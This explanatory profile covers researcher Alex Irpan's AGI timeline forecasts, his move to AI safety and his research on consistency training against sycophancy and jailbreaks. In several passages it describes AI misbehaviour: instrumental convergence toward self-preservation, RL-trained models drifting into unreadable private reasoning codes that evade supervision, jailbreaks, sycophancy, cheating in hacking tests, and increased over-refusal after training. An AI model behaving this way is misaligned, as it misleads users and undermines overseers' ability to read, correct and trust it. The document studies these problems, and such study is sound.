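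Another objection was that recent progress had been unusually fast because researchers were combining existing good ideas, and that it would slow once they had used those up. He agreed that fewer such ideas were left than in 2020, but replied that nobody can say when more will appear. That supports wide uncertainty more than it supports early dates.

He had less to say to people who thought that scaling itself might become too difficult, and admitted that he had no specific argument against them. Meta's published logbook for OPT, a large language model, was full of numerical failures and mysterious spikes, one of which the team traced to an accidental software upgrade. Irpan doubted that such problems would ever become intractable, and pointed to the Apollo and Manhattan projects as big efforts that had scaled. Both are famous because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often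 such efforts fail.

The bearish argument about physical work weakens the case for an early date the most, because it follows from Irpan's own definition of AGI. Plumbing, nursing, construction and other physical jobs surely make up more than 5% of economically valuable work, so a program that beat every office worker in 2028 would still not be AGI in his sense. Irpan accepted this. He thought that doing real tasks well probably requires data from the physical world, which most training data doesn't come from, though he didn't think intelligence needs a body. His answer was again that models could help to generate the missing data, and he co-led the AutoRT robot project partly to get more of it.

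### Do the numbers follow?

In 2020 Irpan warned readers not to expect an argument for his specific dates, or for a shift of ten years instead of five or fifteen, because both were "driven by a gut feeling". He wanted readers to look at his reasons and adjust their own forecasts.

In 2024 he did give an argument about the shape of the forecast, based on two hypotheses. Under the scaling hypothesis, larger models are enough to solve the remaining problems. Under the other, scaling runs out before AGI and the field needs ideas far from its current methods, which will take a while to find. Irpan thought the evidence favoured scaling, and that AGI would not take that long if scaling continued but would take much longer if it stopped. This was his main reason for bringing the 10% date forward while leaving the 50% and 90% dates unchanged.

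His dates imply an annual chance of AGI, given that it has not arrived yet. Irpan did not publish this calculation, but it is easy to do. Take each date as the end of the year. The chance of no AGI is 90% at the end of 2028 and 75% at the end of 2035, seven years later, so the annual chance in between is

1 − (0.75 ÷ 0.90)^(1/7) ≈ 2.6%

The table compares his forecast with an invented one based on a literal reading of the two hypotheses. In the invented forecast, there is a 60% chance that scaling is enough and a 40% chance that new ideas are necessary. AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years in the first case and within 40 years in the second. The annual chance of AGI stays constant within each case.

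| Period | Annual chance implied by Irpan's dates | Annual chance in the invented forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| 2029–2035 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 2036–2045 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 2046–2070 | 6.2% | 2.8% |

In the invented forecast, the annual chance of AGI falls because every year without AGI is some evidence that scaling was not enough. If 2045 ends with no AGI, the probability of the scaling hypothesis will have dropped from 60% to 32%. In Irpan's forecast, the annual chance rises the longer scaling fails to produce AGI.

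The annual chance of AGI could rise under either hypothesis, because tools improve and computing gets cheaper in both cases. His own argument about tools supports this, so a rising curve is consistent with his reasons. The early numbers are harder to explain. Suppose scaling has a better than even chance of being enough. Then even if the whole 25% chance of AGI by 2035 came from scaling, the chance of AGI by that date given that scaling works would be less than 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 50%. AGI would therefore probably take more than twelve years even if scaling works, although he didn't expect it to take that long in that case.

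Seven months later, in his post about moving to AI safety, Irpan (2024) wrote that there was a "low chance" that the current paradigm would reach superhuman AI. Superhuman AI is harder to reach than AGI, but this statement fits his numbers better than the January argument does. If scaling has, say, a 30% chance of being enough, he can give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2035 and still expect it to arrive quickly if scaling works.

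The change from 2020 to 2024 is also odd. Irpan raised the chance of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 25% and left the chance by 2045 at 50%, so all 15 points came from the decade in between. This fixed a problem readers had noticed in the 2020 forecast, which put 10% on the next fifteen years and 40% on the following ten. The annual chance jumped from about 0.7% to 5.7% at the end of 2035 for no obvious reason. But the probability after 2045 mostly covers futures in which scaling isn't enough. If the evidence had made those futures less likely, some of that probability should also have moved to earlier years, and none did. Either his evidence supports a median earlier than 2045, or it was weaker than he made it sound.

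### Next to other forecasts

Other people's forecasts have swung widely since then. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, describes a period of scepticism about early AGI in 2025. Then, in early 2026, many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, according to the organisation.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, was among the forecasters that moved their dates earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such an AI might still be no use for most other work, so it could arrive long before AGI in Irpan's sense. Kokotajlo's even odds by mid 2028 therefore don't contradict Irpan's 10% chance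 of AGI by 2028.

In August 2024 Irpan placed himself between the general public and the people building frontier language models, and said both sides had told him a 10% chance of AGI in five years was crazy.

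## Why did Irpan move to AI safety, and what has he argued since?

In August 2024, a month after changing teams, Irpan explained the move on his blog. He said he wanted a change, was more interested in agents than in robots, and was worried about risk. He might well have left robotics even without that worry.

Irpan had been on the robotics team longer than his manager or the two before, and had thought about leaving three years earlier. Another researcher told him he was staying in robotics because research rewards specialists. Irpan thought that made sense, but he expected other fields to face similar problems soon and some of his robotics experience to carry over.

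He had also always cared more about the agents than the hardware. He had stayed in robotics because a method either works on a real robot or it doesn't. By 2024 language models were starting to act as agents in software, and he reasoned that useful software agents would arrive before any general-purpose robot. His favourite training method, RL, had lost ground to imitation in robotics, while language model developers were finding new uses for it. He added that he shouldn't have to justify the move by its impact, since he found the problem of getting agents to choose good actions interesting.

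The job change is therefore weak evidence that he had become more alarmed, and he didn't say that his estimate of the risk had risen.

### The seven tenets

Irpan set out his case for safety work as seven "core tenets" that build on each other. He starts with the problem, familiar to everyone in machine learning, that a system often optimises a different objective from the one its designers care about. This happens because the real objective is hard to describe or a substitute is easier to optimise. He gives the example of classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. People want them to be accurate, but training minimises a smoother substitute, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the right label.

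A classifier can have a lower loss than another and still make more mistakes. Suppose one classifier chooses between two labels and gives the right one a probability of 0.51 on each of ten images. It gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.67. A second classifier gives the right label 0.99 on nine images and 0.4 on the tenth. It gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.10, so training to minimize loss favors the second classifier.

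His next tenet is that systems generalise poorly in cases their designers didn't think to test. A system may mishandle a strange input, or several solutions may fit the training data when only one is intended. He says people currently deal with both problems by carefully inspecting test results, trying small examples and asking how far to trust their own measurements.

He doubts that this will keep working for systems whose output is too good for people to judge or too plentiful to check. He also doubts that superhuman systems will do the right thing without better supervision than people can now provide. He expects superhuman AI in his lifetime, and thinks current methods have a low chance of getting all the way there, but a higher one than he is comfortable with.

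Two further beliefs support the tenets. Irpan thought intelligence could go far beyond the human level, because evolution is slow and the species that took over the planet is therefore probably about the least intelligent one that could have built modern civilisation. He also believed in instrumental convergence, the theory that a system can develop a tendency to keep itself running even if nobody trained it to, because staying on helps with most goals. He thought this would take a very strong model and that no model had reached that point by 2024. He also thought AI could transform society before AGI, because a lab that can afford to train a model can afford to run millions of copies of it.

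Irpan's argument is strongest at the start, where the boat and the summariser illustrate it, and weakest on superhuman systems. He writes that he is "not sold" on present supervision scaling up, which is a reason to investigate but not evidence that it will fail. He admits that alignment problems may be overblown. Language models' existing common sense might grow with them, they might generalise people's intentions correctly, and regulation like that for workplaces and medicines might catch the rare mistakes. He doesn't think this likely but gives little argument against it.

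His view of the market is better supported. Companies have solved some alignment problems because customers won't pay for a model that ignores them. He once thought that having people use AI products in low-stakes settings would be the best thing for alignment. ChatGPT did that, and he was disappointed by how little safety research followed. A company can also make money where the hard problems don't come up.

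### Two percent

Irpan once estimated his "P(doom)", the probability that AI wrecks everything, at around 2%. He reached this figure by multiplying the probabilities of a sequence of steps: that transformative AI arrives by a given date, that it develops goals if it exists, that it seeks power if it has goals, and that it succeeds if it seeks power.

He published the total without the individual answers. As an invented example, answers of 50%, 50%, 40% and 20% would produce it, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.02. Raising each answer by half, to 75%, 75%, 60% and 30%, gives a total of about 10%. The 2% is therefore a very rough number, because being somewhat more pessimistic at each step makes the total five times as high. His questions also cover only disasters in which the AI itself seeks power. The risk of people using AI to do terrible things would add to the total.

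Irpan wrote that he is the kind of person who thinks a 2% risk of doom is worth looking at. He had already said he wasn't working out expected utilities, and he offered no calculation. But if doom meant the death of everyone alive, a 2% chance of it would amount to about 160 million expected deaths, which is plenty of reason to work on the problem if the work helps.

### Does safety work help?

Irpan lists several cases in which AI safety work may have increased risk. People motivated by safety produced the scaling laws that guide the training of the largest models. RLHF led to InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. Better tests helped developers improve their models faster, without matching guarantees of safety. Representation engineering, a way of reading and adjusting a model's internal states, became popular with open-source developers because it made safeguards easier to remove.

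Critics conclude that safety researchers are insincere or confused. Irpan replies that nobody can disprove such a charge immediately, that later actions have to settle it, and that aiming for safety while confused is better than not aiming for it at all. His reply addresses motives, but not the harder objection that well-meant work could speed up dangerous systems more than it makes them safer. He thinks current work is making progress on aligning superhuman systems, but he doesn't say which work or how much progress.

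He also separates the research field from the community around it. Much of the early writing on AI risk came from effective altruists, who use calculation to decide how to do good, and from rationalists, a Bay Area movement centred on the forum LessWrong. People who say they are attacking the field are often attacking these groups. Irpan had connections to effective altruism from about 2015 to 2018, as a supporter more than a member, and by 2024 he didn't feel much affinity or hatred towards it. He insists that people can think AI safety matters without endorsing anything else these groups believe.

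AI safety had put him off in the early 2010s because it was so theoretical. He enjoyed the mathematics but doubted that it would matter. By 2024 the field had a lot of experimental work, which suited him better. He also considered fairness research, but much of it dealt with classifiers, such as those that score loan applicants, and he wanted to work on systems that act.

### Imitation or reinforcement

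OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gave Irpan a more specific worry about RL and search. In December 2024 he asked readers to imagine two equally capable AGI-level systems, one that learned mostly from examples, with a little RL at the end, and another that started with a few examples and then went through a great deal of RL and search. He thought the first was "like, 5x-50x more likely to be aligned".

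He declined to give absolute odds. If the ratio compares probabilities, a ratio of 5 leaves the RL system at most a 20% chance of being aligned, and a ratio of 50 at most 2%, because the imitator's chance can't exceed 100%. If he meant betting odds, the claim is weaker. For an imitator with a 90% chance of being aligned, or odds of 9 to 1, dividing the odds by 5 gives the RL system a 64% chance, and dividing by 50 gives about 15%. He did not say how he derived the range, and said his argument needed only the narrower claim that people would find the imitator much easier to supervise.

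His reasoning was that a model that imitates human text probably makes decisions somewhat more like a human, even if its internal workings differ. With heavy RL, everything depends on how well the reward and the data specify what people want. He thought RLHF had avoided this problem because of its penalty for drifting from the original model. In the usual version, training maximises

reward − β × ln(p_new ÷ p_old)

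where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the model being trained and the original model give to an answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training makes an answer 1,000 times likelier than it was, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(1,000), or about 0.69. Garbled text that the original would almost never write has to earn a large reward to be worth it.

Users had reported that summaries of o1's reasoning sometimes switched into Chinese or Sanskrit for no apparent reason. This reminded Irpan of a 2017 Facebook experiment in which two agents learned from human dialogues how to bargain over a set of items, then practised on each other with RL. Too much practice turned their English into nonsense, because the reward did not favour readable text. Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down robots that had invented their own language. Irpan had found the coverage laughable,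 but he thought a similar drift was less funny in o1, a much more powerful model that had probably not trained against an opponent.

Irpan used coloured shapes to explain how RL might push a model towards short private codes that people can't read, an idea he labelled as speculation. Suppose there are five colours and five shapes, making 25 objects. A speaker could memorise a separate letter for each object and name any of them with one symbol. Or the speaker could memorise five letters for colours and five numbers for shapes, only ten symbols in all, and use two each time. People have limited memories, which favours the second kind of language. RL might favour the first kind in a model, which can remember a great deal but has a limited budget for thinking.

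### Has reasoning stayed readable?

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained with heavy RL and a tiny drift penalty, is the closest thing to a test. Its reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. But it also grew much longer during training, so pressure to be brief can't be the main cause. DeepSeek blamed the mixture of English and Chinese in the pretraining data. The Facebook explanation also fits, because DeepSeek rewarded correct answers, not readable ones. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. So Irpan was right that the reasoning would become hard to read, but developers can address this if they accept some loss of performance.

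Supervisors could also still get some use from a model's reasoning in 2026. In AISI's hacking tests, people could read a model's reasoning about whether a step was cheating.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Irpan's published safety research deals with a more tractable problem. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) studies models that behave well when asked plainly but badly when irrelevant text is added to the same request. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Irpan and Alexander Matt Turner contributed equally, and the other authors were Mark Kurzeja, David Elson and Rohin Shah.

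The usual remedy is to collect good answers and train on them, but such collections go out of date when the developer changes its rules or the model outgrows whatever wrote the answers. The team used the model's own answer to the plain request as the target instead. They tried two ways of doing this:

- **Matching outputs** (bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, which other researchers had introduced). The model answers the plain request, then trains to give the same answer when the extra text is there.
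- **Matching internal activations** (activation consistency training, or ACT, which was new). The model trains to bring the numbers inside its network close to those the plain request produces. The loss is the average squared distance between the two sets, over every layer and over the stretch of text that both prompts end with.

A quick experiment had made ACT look promising. When the team copied the plain prompt's activations directly into the small Gemma 2 2B model, it avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training the model with ACT raised that rate only to 64%.

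They tested four of Google's open Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash with its written reasoning turned off. BCT and ACT did about equally well on sycophancy. Gemma 3 4B resisted a user's wrong suggestion 62.1% of the time before training, 74.0% after BCT and 73.3% after ACT. Gemini had less room to improve. It went from 86.0% to 89.2% with BCT and to 86.7% with ACT, though the ACT result is within the margin of error of no change.

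The jailbreak results for Gemini differ much more. The table also includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training | Harmful requests answered, ClearHarm | Harmful requests answered, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
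| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

BCT nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks on ClearHarm, but refusals rose from about 6% to about 25% on average across the two harmless sets. Irpan and colleagues point out that these requests were picked for looking harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Some milder BCT settings raised refusals less, and the team expected that mixing in examples of harmless requests would fix the problem, though they didn't test this. The harmless sets are also small, with 86 and 105 prompts. Another copy of Gemini judged the answers. The team checked its verdicts on refusals in a sample weighted towards hard cases and agreed with 79% of them.

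The team had expected ACT to be either impossible to train or much better than BCT, because it acts on the model's internal processing. They reported instead that ACT was at best slightly better, though it usually caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

Consistency training addresses Irpan's tenet about poor generalisation, because it extends good behaviour to inputs nobody had covered. It does less for his worry about superhuman systems, because it needs plain requests that the model already handles well, and people had to design the filters that selected them. The team acknowledges that a model that starts with bad behaviour could learn to be consistently bad.

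### His writing since 2025

In *Who is AI For?*, from April 2025, Irpan made a point that his 2% doesn't cover. He wrote that people talk about the probability of doom as if everything else would be wonderful. He thought that even if the existential risks were overblown, AI wouldn't be good for the world unless the field worked at it. The post had 356 views by August 2025, according to the figures he gave in *Ten Years Later*, while the o1 post had 5,230.

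Irpan complained that AI developers were building AI for people like themselves. They respected mathematics contests and could easily check code, so models got good at both. He quoted the historian Dan Cohen, who counted 16 questions on history and over 1,200 on mathematics among the 3,000 in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Filmmakers who tried an early version of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, found that its developers hadn't thought about how to describe a camera movement. Irpan feared that the field would keep improving whatever it could measure and end with a final victory of capital over labour. He had no detailed plan for avoiding this beyond consulting more outsiders and choosing more deliberately what to work on.

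That November, Irpan (2025) wrote about the anger at generative AI. He thought one common complaint, that its output is poor quality, had become harder to defend, because surveys suggested that even people who hate AI-generated work can't always recognise it.

In March 2026 Irpan publicly supported the AI company Anthropic in its lawsuit against the US Department of War. The department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to weaken its contract's limits on military use of its model Claude. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* that more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees had signed a brief supporting Anthropic. Irpan was one of the signatories, and in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (2026) he stressed that everyone had signed in a personal capacity.

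Irpan argued that the limit on domestic surveillance now is the effort of compiling everything the government holds on a citizen, and that AI could remove most of that effort. He didn't want fully autonomous weapons to exist, and thought AI wasn't reliable enough for them anyway. The one exception he could think of was shooting down a missile already in flight when a person couldn't react in time. He accepted that the government could cancel a contract whose terms it disliked, but objected to punishing the company afterwards. He knew that signing might affect his career, but didn't expect it to matter much.

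The brief also shows that he was still at Google in March 2026. His August 2026 post doesn't name his employer, but it shows that AI risk still concerned him. He wrote that model misbehaviour "does not feel handled", and noted with some dismay that most of his posts that year had been about AI.

Irpan also found it strange that some people he knew were making models more capable while doubting whether the technology should exist. He could see the logic of wanting to be the person in charge, but wondered whether it applied to one of thousands of ordinary engineers. He had decided that doing something about the problem was a better use of his time than persuading the people he knew to work on safety.
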